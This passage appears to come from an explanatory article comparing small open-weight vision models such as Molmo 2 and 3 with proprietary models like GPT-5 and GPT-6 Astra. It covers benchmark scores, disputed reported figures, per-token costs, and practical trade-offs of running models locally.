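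Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and sells the results, has a *Molmo2-8B* page that compares the model only with open-weight models of 4 to 40 billion parameters that, like Molmo 2, don't reason at length. The page includes no proprietary models.

Developers can also supply independent evidence when they test other companies' models. Clark and colleagues at Ai2 list GPT-5 at 89.6 on ChartQA, whereas the Qwen Team reported 59.7. Ai2 develops competing models and had no reason to inflate GPT-5's score, so its figure strengthens the case that answer format or some other fault in the run caused the lower score. OpenVLThinkerV2 scores 87.4, which puts it 28 points ahead of GPT-5 by the Qwen Team's figure but two points behind by Ai2's.

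### The gap on broad tasks

Molmo 2 8B averages 81.7 on Ai2's eleven image benchmarks, against 83.7 for GPT-5 and 81.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But its results on individual benchmarks differ widely from GPT-5's. It leads GPT-5 by 21 points on PixMo-Count and trails it by 29 on MMMU (53.0 against 81.8) and by 24 on MathVista (58.9 against 82.7).

Ai2's claim that Molmo 2 passed Gemini 2.5 Pro on images depends on a single benchmark, PixMo-Count, which Ai2 made itself. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Molmo 2, 82.0 to 81.1, and GPT-5's lead over Molmo 2 doubles to 4.2 points.

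The gap is wider on harder inputs. On questions about several images, Molmo 2 8B averages 56.4, GPT-5 72.1 and Gemini 3 Pro 81.9. On long videos, Molmo 2 8B averages 64.1 and GPT-5 76.3. Newer proprietary models seem to be further ahead, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra led 8B models by 13 to 20 points on the video tests described earlier.

Astra does much that a model of this size does not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a model for computer use, browsing, software engineering and science, and reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. According to Faisal, Molmo 3's model cards rule out coding, tool use and computer use. Molmo 3 is a perception tool, and all 13 skills are ones it was built for.

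### When a lower score is the better choice

A small model can be the right choice even where it scores lower, because it can cost much less. Roboflow, which earns money when people build vision software, lists prices of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra and about $0.46 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct.

At Roboflow's listed prices, reading 100,000 scanned pages at 1,500 input and 200 output tokens each costs about $2,500 with Astra and $27 with the Qwen model. If the small model makes one more error per hundred pages, a firm using it would have 1,000 extra errors and would save money only if each cost less than about $2.47 on average to find and fix. That may be true of misread invoice numbers but certainly isn't true of misread drug doses. A cheaper proprietary model would narrow the price difference.

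A clinic that may not send patients' scans to another company has to use a model it can run itself, which rules out GPT-6 Astra. Ai2 recommends a graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory for Molmo 3 4B, which scored slightly higher than the 8B version on depth. Long videos and large sets of images need more memory.

Researchers can also build on an open model in ways its developers didn't plan. Ai2 describes a system from Harvard and the Broad Institute that uses Molmo's pointing to track animals in laboratory videos without retraining.

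Models with open weights can still come with restrictions. Ai2 released Molmo 2 under a license that allows commercial use, but warns that some of the training data is limited to academic and non-commercial research, and asks users to check. Some of the training code and data promised for Molmo 3 were still unavailable the day after its release.

Running a model locally also takes staff time, which matters most for small jobs. For 1,000 pages instead of 100,000, the firm would save about $25, less than an hour of setting up the small model would cost.
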